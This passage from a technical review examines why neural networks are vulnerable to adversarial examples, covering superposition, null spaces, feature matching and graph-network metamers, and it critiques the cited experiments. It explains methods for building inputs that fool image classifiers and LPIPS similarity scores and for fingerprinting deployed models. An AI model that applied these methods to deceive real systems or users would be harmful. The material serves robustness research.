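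The second step uses a result from topology: a continuous map between spaces of different dimension cannot be both injective and onto (reaching every possible output). Badger accepts that networks are continuous and that they are not injective over all possible inputs, but claims that training pushes them towards an injective map. They therefore come to resemble a discontinuous map, with places where a tiny change in the input produces a large change in the output. These near-jumps would be the adversarial examples.

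To test this, Badger compared a small random change to an input with one from the fast gradient sign method, which moves every input number by the same amount, in whichever direction increases the network's error. For each change, Badger divided the distance the output moved by the distance the input moved, then took the ratio of the two results. At a true discontinuity, this ratio should grow without limit as the changes shrink.

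The main test used three autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input. One never narrowed below the size of its input. The other two narrowed from 2,000 units, one to 250 and the other to 125, before widening again. The ratio was larger in networks with a narrower middle layer. In a classifier, the ratio also rose with training, and the smallest distance between outputs rose from 0.03 to about 3.

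The topological step does not follow, because a continuous map can separate any finite number of points. For example, projecting the 60,000 MNIST training images onto a randomly chosen direction turns each image into a single number, and with probability 1 no two different images get the same number. This projection is linear and never increases the distance between two images, so it has no discontinuity or anything close to one. The theorem concerns maps that are injective on a whole region of space, not just on a finite training set.

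A classifier with ten outputs needs little room to keep the output vectors for 60,000 images at least a distance d apart. A grid with four positions along each of ten axes has more than a million points, so a range of 3d per output is enough. In one dimension, the same separation would need a range of 59,999d, and a map from a small region to such a range would have to be steep. With ten outputs, how steep the network must be depends mainly on how close together the images lie and how far apart training pushes their outputs.

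The autoencoder results also have a simpler explanation. A narrow layer discards most of a random change, which lowers the denominator of Badger's ratio even if the network's response to an attack stays the same. Measured by Euclidean distance, a linear map that keeps 250 of 784 directions intact and drops the rest has a ratio of about 1.8, and one that keeps 125 has a ratio of about 2.5, although neither map amplifies any change. The network with the narrowest layer was also deeper than the one with the 250-unit layer, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of width.

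Another of Badger's experiments is evidence against compression as the main cause. It used a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce pictures that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The generator's ratio was far higher than that of the autoencoder with the 250-unit layer, although the widest and narrowest layers were in roughly the same proportion in both networks. Before training, the generator's ratio hardly grew as the changes shrank, and Badger concludes that the training procedure was responsible. The result does not follow from the theorem, because the generator turns 100 numbers into several hundred, and a map to more dimensions can be both continuous and injective.

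### Strengthening the directions that remain

Compression might increase sensitivity for a sounder reason. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) consider weight matrices in which a few directions dominate, so deleting the others would have little effect. If the overall size of the weights stays the same, the dominant directions must be stronger than in an evenly balanced matrix.

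For example, a matrix's size can be measured by the square root of the sum of its squared weights, which equals the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. A matrix with 100 singular values of 1 has size 10 and never lengthens a change to its input. A matrix with four singular values of 5 and 96 of 0 also has size 10, but it stretches changes along four directions fivefold, which an attacker can exploit.

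The general result is an upper limit. For a square matrix W with h rows and k dominant directions, the largest stretch is at most

(1 − ε)/(1 − β) × (√h / k) × (size of W),

where ε measures how much of the total lies outside the dominant directions and β how unequal the dominant ones are. In the example, ε and β are both zero and the limit is 25, well above the true value of 5. A higher limit permits more sensitivity without proving it, although Barsbey and colleagues also derive lower limits that point the same way. In their experiments, more compressible networks were easier to attack. This remained so after adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked inputs as well as ordinary ones.

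The condition about overall size is essential. Setting 96 of the first matrix's 100 singular values to zero and leaving the other four at 1 removes 96 directions, but the matrix's largest stretch is still 1. Discarding directions raises sensitivity only if training enlarges the remaining weights to compensate.

### Explanations that do not start from lost information

The oldest of the main rival explanations is local linearity, the idea that many invisible changes to pixels add up to a large change in the network's score. If the score is a weighted sum of n pixels and an attacker moves each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score changes by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With weights of average size 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the score changes by about 0.8 for an MNIST digit and 150 for an image with 150,528 numbers. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial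 examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, trace this idea to a 2015 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, but object that attacks in many small steps work better than attacks in one step, which would not happen if networks were linear over the relevant distance.

A second explanation, from Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, is that networks rely on patterns that people do not use, which predict the label but can be reversed by small changes. The best evidence is an experiment whose result *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) lists among the facts any theory must explain. The experimenters slightly alter a picture of a dog so that a network classifies it as a cat, then label it "cat". A new network trained on such mislabelled pictures classifies unaltered pictures correctly, so the alterations must contain patterns that distinguish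 cats from dogs. This explanation attributes the sensitivity to information that the network keeps and people ignore, rather than to information lost in many-to-one layers.

The third family of explanations is based on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, a random point typically lies 0.018 from any given equator, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. Any boundary that divides the sphere into equal halves is at least as close to most points as an equator is. If images filled such a sphere evenly, almost every image would be near a class boundary for any network. But real images don't fill the space evenly, and networks that resist attacks take images with the same number of pixels as networks that don't.

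Salvatore and colleagues offer a version that avoids this last problem and is more directly about preimages. They consider all inputs that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90 per cent confidence. They argue that if this region extends in nearly every direction, it will pass close to any picture, including pictures of other things. In a simple model, they treat the region as a randomly placed ellipsoid in a 3,072-dimensional space. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from very low to the full 3,072, its average squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50.

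They sampled these regions by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network was confident. To estimate a region's dimension, they used the participation ratio, which is high when the samples vary equally in many directions. This ratio was about 3,060 for a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with about 10 for real pictures of one class. Among 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had lower ratios, down to about 250, and their regions were further from random starting points.

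These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the two measurements are not independent. If a region lies close to every starting point, the samples barely move from their initial noise, which varies equally in all directions, so a short distance automatically produces a high participation ratio. The fixed 90 per cent confidence threshold also picks out a much more extreme set of inputs for a robust network than for a standard one. On correctly classified test images, robust networks typically have a confidence of only 60 to 70 per cent, whereas standard networks often exceed 95 per cent.

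Even if the account is right, it does not show that any particular layer is responsible for the sensitivity. Every useful classifier maps large sets of inputs to the same output, and on this account the sensitivity depends on where those sets lie.

### Superposition

The proposal that ties compression most closely to sensitivity concerns how networks store what they have learned. Many researchers think that networks represent properties of their input, such as the presence of wheels, as directions in activation space. They call these properties features. A layer with 512 activations can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. If the network uses more directions than that, some of them must overlap, and activating one feature then partly activates others. Representing features this way is called superposition, and the unwanted activation is called interference.

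This kind of overlap is common. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) that ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, computes its 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers. The language model Llama 3 8B uses 4,096 numbers to choose among more than 128,000 tokens.

Suppose a layer stores 101 features in 100 dimensions. Each of the first 100 has its own axis, and the last points equally along all of them, so it overlaps with each by 0.1. When a later layer reads the last feature, it gets that feature's true strength plus a tenth of the sum of the others. On ordinary inputs few features are active at once, so the error stays small. But if an attacker raises every feature by 0.05, the reading rises by 0.55, of which only 0.05 comes from the feature itself. The effect is milder if the limit is on the Euclidean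 length of the change, because the overlaps then raise the largest possible change in the reading, per unit of length, only from 1 to 1.41.

This layer is also many-to-one, because raising the last feature by 1 and lowering each of the others by 0.1 leaves all 100 activations unchanged. Packing 101 features into 100 activations makes the layer insensitive to this combination of changes and causes unwanted responses to others.

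*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested the connection in very small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. When many features are active at once, interference between them causes large reconstruction errors, and the network represents only about as many features as it has dimensions. It represents more when most features are zero on any given input, so researchers can control superposition by changing how often features are active. Vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis used a version of these networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units.

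Gorton and Lewis found the same overall pattern with a more conventional attack on 30 such networks, except that vulnerability dipped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Changing how often features are active also changes the inputs used to measure vulnerability. They argue that this should make networks with more superposition look less vulnerable, so it would hide the effect rather than create it.

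These experiments also separate superposition from the loss of directions. In every network, the layer that maps 100 features to 20 units has a null space of at least 80 dimensions. A network that represents only 20 features loses as many directions as one that represents all 100, provided both use all 20 dimensions, yet their vulnerability differs greatly. The number of lost directions therefore cannot explain this difference. The networks differ in how they arrange the features they represent.

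Adversarial training made the small networks less vulnerable and reduced the number of features per dimension. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) investigated which features such networks drop. In the main experiment, 30 features were set to 6 times their normal strength and 70 to 0.2 times, with the weak features representing the fragile patterns of the Ilyas account. At all four levels of feature activity tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. A network with ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels.

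The set-up made this outcome likely. The attacker's budget was a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 1 or slightly more, whereas a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. The attacker could make a change several times larger than any weak feature, so storing that feature would have helped the network little. Still, the result is a clear case of a network that became harder to attack successfully by discarding more of its input.

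Evidence from full-sized networks is less direct, because nobody can yet control the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis took versions of ResNet-18 with different amounts of adversarial training and fitted a sparse autoencoder to each. A sparse autoencoder is trained to rebuild a network's activations from a few features at a time. The activations of the more robust versions were easier to rebuild, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. Another possible explanation, though they could think of none, is that the activations of robust networks may vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to rebuild whether or not the features overlap.

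They also found that attacks activate extra features. In the last stage of the network, ordinary images activated 126 features on average. A strong, multi-step attack raised the average to 351, while a weaker, single-step attack raised it only to 128. The increase fits the idea that attackers exploit many small overlaps at once, though any attack that produces unusual activations might have a similar effect.

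### Superposition in classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues designed a task in which the true label is always known, even after any change to the input. Each class has its own group of input numbers, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. The network compresses the input into m numbers, fewer than the number of classes, and then computes a score for each class.

Compression can force a network to make mistakes. Suppose there are four classes with one input number each, and the correct class is the one with the largest number. The network stores only x₁ − x₃ and x₂ − x₄, and uses these and their negatives as the four class scores. For the input (0.9, 0.8, 0, 0), the scores are 0.9, 0.8, −0.9 and −0.8, so the network correctly predicts class 1. Raising x₃ to 0.2 lowers the first score to 0.7, and the prediction changes to class 2, even though x₁ is still the largest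 input. The network cannot avoid this error without making another, because (0.7, 0.8, 0, 0) produces the same two stored numbers and belongs to class 2.

The same network also makes the opposite mistake of keeping its prediction when the correct answer changes. Adding 0.6 to both x₁ and x₃ turns (0.1, 0.5, 0, 0) into (0.7, 0.5, 0.6, 0). This changes the correct answer from class 2 to class 1, but the stored numbers and the prediction stay the same. Both failures arise because the network keeps the difference between x₁ and x₃ and loses their sum.

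When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned to store the classes at right angles, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. A layer can store classes this way without being injective. For example, with ten classes and three inputs per class, a layer that stores the sum of each class's inputs reduces 30 numbers to 10. The 20 directions it loses are shifts within a class that don't change the class's sum, so they don't change the correct answer either.

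Overlap isn't always harmful. If three classes share two dimensions and their directions are 120 degrees apart, each class's score equals 1.5 times its input minus half the sum of all three inputs. That sum is the same for every class, so the class with the largest input always gets the largest score, and the network always answers correctly. The network loses only the sum, which the task doesn't require.

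In the networks with too few dimensions, a search procedure found attacks that pointed in almost the same direction as the theoretical optimum (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions). This is weaker support than it seems, because a search that follows the slope of a linear network will find roughly this direction with or without superposition. The transfer results are more informative. An attack on one network fooled another, separately trained network 98 per cent of the time when correlated inputs had led both to arrange their classes in the same way, and 5 per cent of the time when the arrangements varied.

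They then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they measured the side effects on classes other than the original and the target, and compared them with the effects predicted from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. In networks without a narrow layer, the correlation also rose, from 0.14 to 0.79, as a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the effective number of dimensions in their representations from 29 to 6.

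This correlation concerns the form of successful attacks, not how often attacks succeed. It would fall anyway as the class directions approached right angles, because few side effects would remain to predict. Attacks on the vision transformers still succeeded with ten dimensions for ten classes, whereas the artificial task had yielded no successful attacks in that setting. Stevinson and colleagues therefore describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. The three-class case shows that whether it is sufficient depends on how the directions are arranged.

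## Experiments that construct collisions in trained networks

Researchers construct collisions in trained networks mainly with null-space methods and optimisation. A null-space method uses a layer's weights to compute a change that does not affect the layer's output, and adds it to an image. The original and changed images then produce the same output at that layer, apart from rounding error. The method requires a layer with a null space, and the layer used is nearly always the network's first. Optimisation adjusts an image's pixels step by step until its activations at a chosen layer resemble those of another image. It works at most layers but usually gives only approximate matches.

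### Exact collisions from the null space

In *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography*, Li and Short (2024) used a small network trained on MNIST digits. Its first layer reduces 784 pixels to 32 numbers, so it has a null space of 752 dimensions. They took a cover image of one digit and a hidden image of another, and split each into a part in the null space and a part perpendicular to it. They then reduced the hidden image's perpendicular part to a fifth of its strength and added it to the cover's null-space part.

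The first layer responds only to the perpendicular part, so it gives the combined picture exactly the same activations as a faint copy of the hidden image. Li and Short had trained the network on images at full and one-fifth strength, and it classified about 99.8 per cent of each correctly. In their published examples, the combined picture looks like the cover digit, but the network confidently labels it as the hidden one.

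The method suits this network because its first layer is narrow. Convolutional networks tend to have a much smaller null space. A single 3 × 3 filter without padding turns a 28 × 28 image into a 26 × 26 grid, which usually leaves a null space of 784 − 676 = 108 dimensions. With several filters, a change must lie in the null space of every filter to leave the layer's output the same, and Li and Short consider this unlikely for six filters. If padding keeps the grid at its original size, even a single filter usually has no null space.

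Chen and colleagues increased the stride of the first convolution in ResNet-50 and other networks before training them on CIFAR-10. In ResNet-50, null-space changes of six sizes, the largest 32 times the smallest, moved the outputs by 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error. Adversarial changes of the same sizes moved the outputs by 5.5 to 11.3.

When the first layer had no null space, Chen and colleagues changed the input along the direction with the least effect. The output moved by 0.0003 for the smallest change and 0.0105 for the largest, roughly in proportion to the size of the change. Both results follow from linear algebra, so the experiments mainly confirm that the computation works in practice.

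### The null-space search

Ozbulak and colleagues, who circulated an early version of their article in 2022, looked for null spaces in 19 existing models. The models included classifiers, segmentation models (which label every pixel) and localisation models (which locate objects). The table gives the nullity of each model's first weight matrix.

| Task | Models with a null space (nullity) | Models without one |
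|---|---|---|
| Classification | AlexNet (299), ResNet-50 (84), DenseNet-121 (85), ViT-Base (13), DeiT-Tiny (576), DeiT-Base (1) | SqueezeNet, VGG-16, Inception-V3, ViT-Large |
| Segmentation | UNet (91), FCN (84), PSPNet (90), MobileNet-V3 (84), Lite R-ASPP (11) | None |
| Localisation | Mask R-CNN (83), Faster R-CNN (11), Keypoint R-CNN (84), RetinaNet (72) | None |

Most of these figures depend on the size of the patches that the first layer processes. AlexNet applies 64 filters to patches of 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, or 363 numbers, so its nullity is at least 363 − 64 = 299. VGG-16 applies 64 filters to patches of 27 numbers, so its shape does not force any loss. The nullity of 84 for MobileNet-V3 looks wrong, because the standard version also starts with patches of 27 numbers and its nullity cannot exceed 27.

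The nullity of a patch carries over to the whole picture only for the vision transformers, whose patches do not overlap.

The null-space search adds a multiple of a null vector to the image. The vector and the multiple can differ for each patch, so the method can alter one part of an image without changing the rest. Ozbulak and colleagues show distorted photographs for which ViT-Base gives the same top five predictions as for the originals.

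In principle the change can be made as strong as desired, but pixel values are bounded. If the change pushes some pixels beyond black or white, clipping them to the valid range alters it, and the collision is no longer exact. The share of directions that produce collisions also varies greatly between models. ViT-Base has 13 in each of 196 patches, or 2,548 in all, which is less than 2 per cent of the total, compared with three quarters for DeiT-Tiny.

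### Collisions added to ordinary attacks

The search can also start from an image that already fools the network. Ozbulak and colleagues first ran a standard attack, such as projected gradient descent, which changes the pixels in many small steps. They then added a null-space change to the attacked image. The new image gets the same wrong prediction, and if the null-space change has a suitable strength, the combined change stays within the attack's original limit per pixel. They did the same with an attack on segmentation models.

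They conclude that adversarial examples are a worse threat than people thought, because each one has countless colliding versions. But there are already infinitely many adversarial examples without null spaces. A network's scores change continuously, so a small enough further change in any direction normally leaves the wrong label in place. The null space adds examples that lie much further away and give exactly the same output, but it does not make the original attack easier. Retraining the later layers to correct one of these colliding images would also correct all the others.

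Ozbulak and colleagues tested LPIPS, a score that estimates how different two pictures look by comparing their activations in a trained network. They compared 100 images with versions altered at several strengths. LPIPS showed no difference within any pair at any strength. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is based on the pixels and falls as the two images differ more, detected the changes.

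The result requires a change that lies in the null space of the network that LPIPS uses. The standard versions of LPIPS use AlexNet, VGG-16 or SqueezeNet, and according to Ozbulak and colleagues, only AlexNet has a null space in its first layer. Their result is a reason not to rely on a single network's activations to measure visual similarity, but it does not mean every version of LPIPS has this weakness.

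They also expect colliding images to get the same heat maps from some methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a prediction. This holds for methods that use only activations and gradients from layers after the collision. It may not hold for Score-CAM, which they also name, because that method runs partly masked copies of the image through the network, and masking a null-space change generally takes it out of the null space.

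### Hiding image content and identifying models

Chen and colleagues suggest using null-space changes to protect private pictures sent to an outside company for analysis. They chose the null-space change that altered each picture the most, with a penalty for pixels outside the valid range. The modified ResNet-50 classified the altered pictures exactly as it classified the originals, but random noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the brightness range lowered its accuracy by 32 percentage points.

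The evidence that the pictures become unrecognisable is weaker. Structural similarity to the original, where 1 means identical, was 0.47 after the null-space changes and 0.68 after the noise, so by this measure the null-space changes altered the pictures more. LPIPS, which measures difference, gave the opposite ranking, with 0.20 for the null-space changes and 0.30 for the noise. Noise at this level usually leaves a photograph recognisable, so changes that hide a picture about as well as the noise does give little protection.

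Chen and colleagues argue that nobody can uniquely determine the original picture, because infinitely many pictures could have produced the altered one. But few of these look like photographs, which narrows the choice. Someone with the network's weights can also remove the null-space part and study the rest, which is everything the network uses.

*Catch-Only-One* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar method for data that only one chosen model should be able to use. The method uses input directions in which changes affect the first layer's output weakly or not at all. If the layer stretches changes in these directions by at most a factor of τ, a change of length L moves its output by at most τL. The collision is therefore approximate, but the method doesn't require a null space.

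On ImageNet, the chosen ResNet-50 classified 80.2 per cent of the heavily altered images correctly, compared with 80.3 per cent of the originals. The other models fell to about 0.1 per cent, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. Wang and colleagues report that attempts to reconstruct the images did not restore the other models' performance.

The changes in this test had a PSNR of 0 decibels. By the usual definition, the average squared change then equals the square of the full brightness range. An ordinary photograph cannot change that much without leaving the valid range, so the altered inputs would be numbers that a model could process but a standard image file could not store.

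Null-space changes could also serve as fingerprints for models. Chen and colleagues found that a change computed from one model left that model's outputs the same but altered another's. A user could submit a picture with and without the change to an online service to check which model the service runs. The user would have to avoid directions that both models ignore. Any two models with DeiT-Tiny's patch size and output length share at least 576 + 576 − 768 = 384 independent directions of this kind per patch. The fingerprint identifies only the first layer, so the two pictures would still get identical outputs if the service retrained all the later layers.

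### Working backwards from a prediction

In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) also used the null spaces of later layers. They started from chosen class probabilities and reversed the network one layer at a time. At each linear layer, they chose an input that gave exactly or nearly the required output, then added a random null-space vector to that input.

Adding a vector at a hidden layer can lead to activations that no input produces. The networks used SELU, an activation function whose output never falls below about −1.76, so the algorithm cannot recover an input for a lower value. It reports an error if the calculation becomes unstable or if the finished image does not give the intended probabilities.

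The method was tested on digit classifiers with one, two and six linear layers. The images for the one-layer network looked slightly like digits, while those for the deeper networks looked like random noise. Every network gave the chosen digit a probability of at least 0.9. For two vision transformers, a standard equation-solving method, started from a random image, also produced images that looked like noise.

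These images match only in their predicted probabilities, and only roughly. Two noise images that both get a probability above 0.9 for "3" can have very different hidden activations. The experiment therefore shows how varied the inputs with one label are, but sharing a label is a weaker condition than colliding at a hidden layer.

### Matching another image's activations

Feature matching makes a small change to a source image so that its activations resemble those of another image, the guide. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, minimised the Euclidean distance between the two sets of activations at a chosen layer, usually allowing each colour value to change by at most 10 out of 255. The result still looked like the source, and they could see no trace of the guide in it.

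One experiment used 100 random pairs of source and guide images on CaffeNet, an early image classifier. Each source image was altered to match the guide's activations at FC7, a layer near the output. CaffeNet assigned 95 of the altered images to the guide's class and none to the source's. Other networks assigned between 97 and 100 per cent to the guide's class.

The match is approximate, and closer at some layers than at others. The table gives the remaining distance between the altered image's activations and the guide's, as a percentage of the original distance between source and guide.

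| Layer | Activations | Limit of 5 | Limit of 10 | Limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second convolution | 186,624 | 79% | 66% | 45% |
| After the next max pooling and normalisation | 43,264 | 80% | 66% | 45% |
| FC7 | 4,096 | 32% | 12% | 5% |

Between the first two rows, max pooling cuts the number of activations to less than a quarter, but the remaining distance hardly changes. Sabour and colleagues also got closer to the guide at the third convolution, which has 64,896 activations, than at the smaller layer before it. So when the pixels can change only slightly, having fewer activations to match does not by itself make matching easier.

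The altered image is a sensitivity-based adversarial example relative to the source. It also forms an approximate collision with the guide, which looks completely different. If the collision were exact, the later layers could not classify both images correctly. With 12 per cent of the distance left, they might be able to, so the experiment does not prove that the earlier layers have lost the necessary information.

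The altered images also had activations that resembled those of natural images. In CaffeNet, 71 per cent of them had the same three nearest neighbours at FC7 as their guide. The resemblance was weaker for images made with an older attack designed only to produce a wrong label.

Sabour and colleagues tested whether local linearity could explain the effect. They replaced the network with its best linear approximation around the source image and repeated the search. The distance to the guide never fell below 80 per cent of its starting value. With the real network and a large enough limit, it fell to half or less at every layer they plotted. They also repeated the search in networks with random weights. At FC7, with a limit of 10, the remaining distance was 26 per cent with the usual random weights and 12 per cent with orthogonal random weights, the same as in the trained network. Feature matching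 therefore does not depend on anything the network has learned.

For some handwritten digits and low-resolution images, the method worked only with a higher limit, which left traces of the guide visible. It also often failed at FC7 in a version of CaffeNet trained further to recognise photographic styles.

*Mimic and Fool* (2019) applies feature matching without keeping the image close to a source. The attack starts from a black image or one fixed photograph and modifies it to match the features that a system extracts from a target image. When the attack starts from the photograph, all the results still look much like it, although each is optimized to match a different target's features. The attack needs only the system's feature extractor, so it does not depend on the system's task.

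### Regions of colliding images

Li, Zhang and Malik looked for entire regions of images with the same activations after a rectifier. For example, if a layer computes max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂), the inputs (2, −1) and (2, −5) both give (2, 0), and so does their average, (2, −3). Any weighted average of inputs that collide at such a layer also collides with them. The colliding inputs therefore form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents.

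To find a corner of this region, Li and colleagues chose a unit that was inactive for the target image. They then adjusted another image to make that unit's input as negative as possible while keeping the active units close to their target values. They repeated this with other units to find more corners. The search does not satisfy the conditions exactly, so the collisions are approximate.

The experiment used an MNIST classifier with 256 units in its first hidden layer and a picture of a 7 as the target. The method found five corners starting from the 7 and another five starting from a different image. The second set clearly did not look like 7s. The network classified all 2,000 random mixtures from each set as 7 with a confidence of 1.0.

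The corners within each set looked much alike. The average distance between them was about 1.3, or 13 per cent of the average distance between two images in the dataset. Reducing 784 pixels to 256 numbers also leaves a null space of at least 528 dimensions, so this network would have collisions even without a rectifier.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs at fc6, a late layer of VGG-16. The network assigned all the mixtures to the target's class, with an average confidence between 0.963 and 0.996. The rule about weighted averages applies here to the activations just before fc6, not to the pixels, so the geometry does not guarantee that the mixtures would succeed.

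To get colliding images with more visible differences, they restricted the search to blends of patches from real photographs, drawn from a collection of 37 million. Starting from a picture of a church, they found a region that collided with a picture of a cleaver. The network classified all the samples as cleavers. An exact collision would have given equal confidence, but the network's average confidence was 0.80 for the samples, compared with 0.999 for the real cleaver.

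Li and colleagues argue that more training data cannot remove such regions, because the regions come from the rectifier, not the weights. But their proof assumes that fewer units are active than the layer has inputs, and training affects how many are active. In a wide enough layer, a target image may collide with no other input.

### Comparing convolution, rectifier and pooling layers

Zhao and Li (2020), in *Exploiting Vulnerability of Pooling in Convolutional Neural Networks by Strict Layer-Output Manipulation*, asked which kind of layer is easiest to exploit. They matched activations at six layers of a small MNIST network with two blocks of convolution, rectifier and max pooling. They tried large changes that keep the prediction and small changes that alter it. Each attempt started from the same data and ran for 800 steps.

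For large changes, matching a convolution's output pulled the noisy starting image back towards the original. Matching a pooling layer's output left the image most different from the original, and matching a rectifier's output produced an intermediate difference. The second pooling layer allowed larger differences than the first. Pooling layers also gave the best results for small changes that altered the prediction.

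Zhao and Li explain the first result by counting equations. Suppose a convolution applies k filters to a grid with c channels and a × a positions, with padding that keeps the grid size the same. It has ca² inputs and ka² outputs. Pooling over separate n × n windows reduces the outputs to ka²/n². There are fewer outputs than inputs if

k < cn².

Without pooling, the condition is k < c, which typical convolutions do not meet. Pooling over 2 × 2 windows relaxes the condition to k < 4c, and many VGG and ResNet blocks meet it.

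The rule is exact only if each output gives one linear equation, as in average pooling. Max pooling also imposes inequalities, which rarely matter for small changes but do matter for the large changes that Zhao and Li wanted. Counting equations is not enough to determine how far an input can move. If a rectifier comes before the pooling, some of the pooled values are zero and impose only inequalities, which leaves more freedom than the rule predicts.

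The rule also treats the input to each block as if one could set it freely. VGG-16's second block, for example, has 64 input channels and 128 filters, so it meets the condition. But its pooled output has 56 × 56 × 128 = 401,408 numbers, far more than the 150,528 in the image. The output first becomes smaller than the image after the fourth pooling layer, where it has 100,352 numbers.

Their test network is a borderline case. Its first convolution applies four filters to one channel, so k and cn² are both 4. With padding, the pooled output has 14 × 14 × 4 = 784 numbers, as many as the image has pixels, so the condition fails. It holds without padding because the output then has only 676 numbers.

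They argue that pooling also helps with small changes because convolutions amplify noise. They estimate that a filter of m × m weights, the largest of size K, multiplies the noise by m²K. But independent noise partly cancels when a filter sums it, so its standard deviation is multiplied by at most mK. For a single-channel 3 × 3 filter with K = 0.2, their formula gives growth by a factor of 1.8, but the noise shrinks to at most 0.6 of its original size.

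The comparison also has limits. Zhao and Li could not usefully measure success rate, because without an oracle the search could change the image until the network gave the desired answer, whatever the image then looked like, so they compared how much the images had changed. All six layers belonged to one small network. The pooled outputs had a quarter as many numbers as the outputs of the convolutions before them, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of taking a maximum from the effect of having fewer numbers to match. Comparing pooling with a convolution that shrinks the grid by the same amount would have tested this.

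### Metamers for graph networks

A model metamer is an input optimised to match a reference input's activations at a chosen layer, regardless of how it looks or sounds to people. The method comes from research on vision and hearing, where human judges try to recognise the metamers. In their 2025 study of graph networks, Xu and colleagues kept a graph's edges but replaced its node features with random ones, then adjusted these features until the first layer's activations resembled those of the original graph.

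They tested six designs on five node-classification datasets. In Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, connected nodes tend to belong to the same class, while in Squirrel and Chameleon they often do not. The table gives the results for GCN, a basic design that averages over neighbours, and Graphormer, which uses attention. Feature similarity is the cosine similarity between the new and original features, as a percentage, and "same label" is the share of nodes whose predicted class stayed the same.

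| Dataset | GCN: feature similarity | GCN: same label | Graphormer: feature similarity | Graphormer: same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 11.4% | 96.4% | 14.8% | 94.6% |
| CiteSeer | 8.0% | 96.1% | 14.0% | 93.2% |
| PubMed | 22.2% | 99.9% | 42.7% | 99.8% |
| Squirrel | 5.0% | 84.3% | 46.3% | 82.8% |
| Chameleon | 7.5% | 88.8% | 19.7% | 86.1% |

Very different features can thus lead to nearly the same predictions. The first-layer activations match only approximately. In GCN, later layers receive only these activations and the unchanged edges, so an exact match would have kept every label. The labels that changed on Squirrel and Chameleon show that the search often failed to find an exact match there.

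This makes the score that Xu and colleagues use to compare networks harder to interpret. The score is sm + (1 − s)(1 − m), where s is the feature similarity and m is the share of unchanged labels. A high score is meant to show that a network keeps its predictions for similar inputs and changes them for different ones. But when the similarity is below one half, the score rises as more labels change. GCN's metamers are less similar to the original on Squirrel than on Cora, yet GCN scores higher on Squirrel (19.2 per cent, compared with 14.1 per cent on Cora) because more of the labels changed. A network can therefore appear to discriminate better because the search for metamers failed.

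Xu and colleagues tried four remedies, and all of them raised the score:

- They replaced the rectifier with ELU, which is one-to-one. This removes the rectifier's collisions but not those of the linear map before it.
- They added skip connections, which they expected to raise the rank of the Jacobian.
- They used adversarial training, which gave the most consistent improvement.
- They increased the hidden layer from 16 to 32 and then 64 units. Cora describes each node with 1,433 features, so even 64 units leave a null space of at least 1,369 dimensions in a layer that maps one such list to its hidden units.

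In four-layer networks, matching a later layer lowered the score. Each network was also retrained on metamers made from the other designs and tested on ordinary data. The largest drop in accuracy was from 75.8 to 71.1 per cent, and many results barely changed. Therefore, although the metamers' features differ greatly from the originals, they still contain patterns that help other networks classify real nodes.

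A search for metamers with different edges failed. In GCN and another design, ChebNet, the new graphs had almost the same structure as the originals, but only about 80 per cent of the labels stayed the same. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that structural metamers do not exist for these models. That cannot be true in general, because a ring of six identical nodes and two rings of three such nodes produce identical activations in standard graph networks. The search may have missed such pairs, or they may be rare when nodes have varied features.

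### Collisions in ordinary data

All these experiments searched for collisions deliberately, and most used the network's weights or gradients. They prove that colliding inputs exist, but not that they occur in normal use. Ozbulak and colleagues say that collisions may also arise without deliberate construction, and leave finding out how often to future work.

Exact collisions between unrelated photographs should be extremely rare. For two photographs to collide in DeiT-Tiny's first layer, their difference must satisfy 192 equations in each of 196 patches, or 37,632 equations in all. Approximate collisions could be more common, because natural pictures may differ mainly in directions that have little effect on a network's activations. None of these experiments measured how often approximate collisions occur.

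Ozbulak and colleagues also suggest comparing models' vulnerability to adversarial examples by their nullity. They plan to test whether the two are related, but their own figures give reason to doubt it. VGG-16 has no null space in its first layer, yet Zhao and Li fooled it with small changes. Total nullity across all layers also partly reflects model size, and is 73,780 for ViT-Large and 27,665 for ViT-Base. Ozbulak and colleagues propose weight decay, which penalises large weights, as one way to reduce nullity, but no training penalty can bring the nullity of DeiT-Tiny's first layer below 576.

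## Experiments that change the architecture or the training

Finding a collision in a trained network shows what the network ignores, but not why. To test whether pooling layers and rectifiers are responsible, researchers can remove or replace them, or train the network differently, and check which errors remain.

### A classifier that keeps everything until the last step

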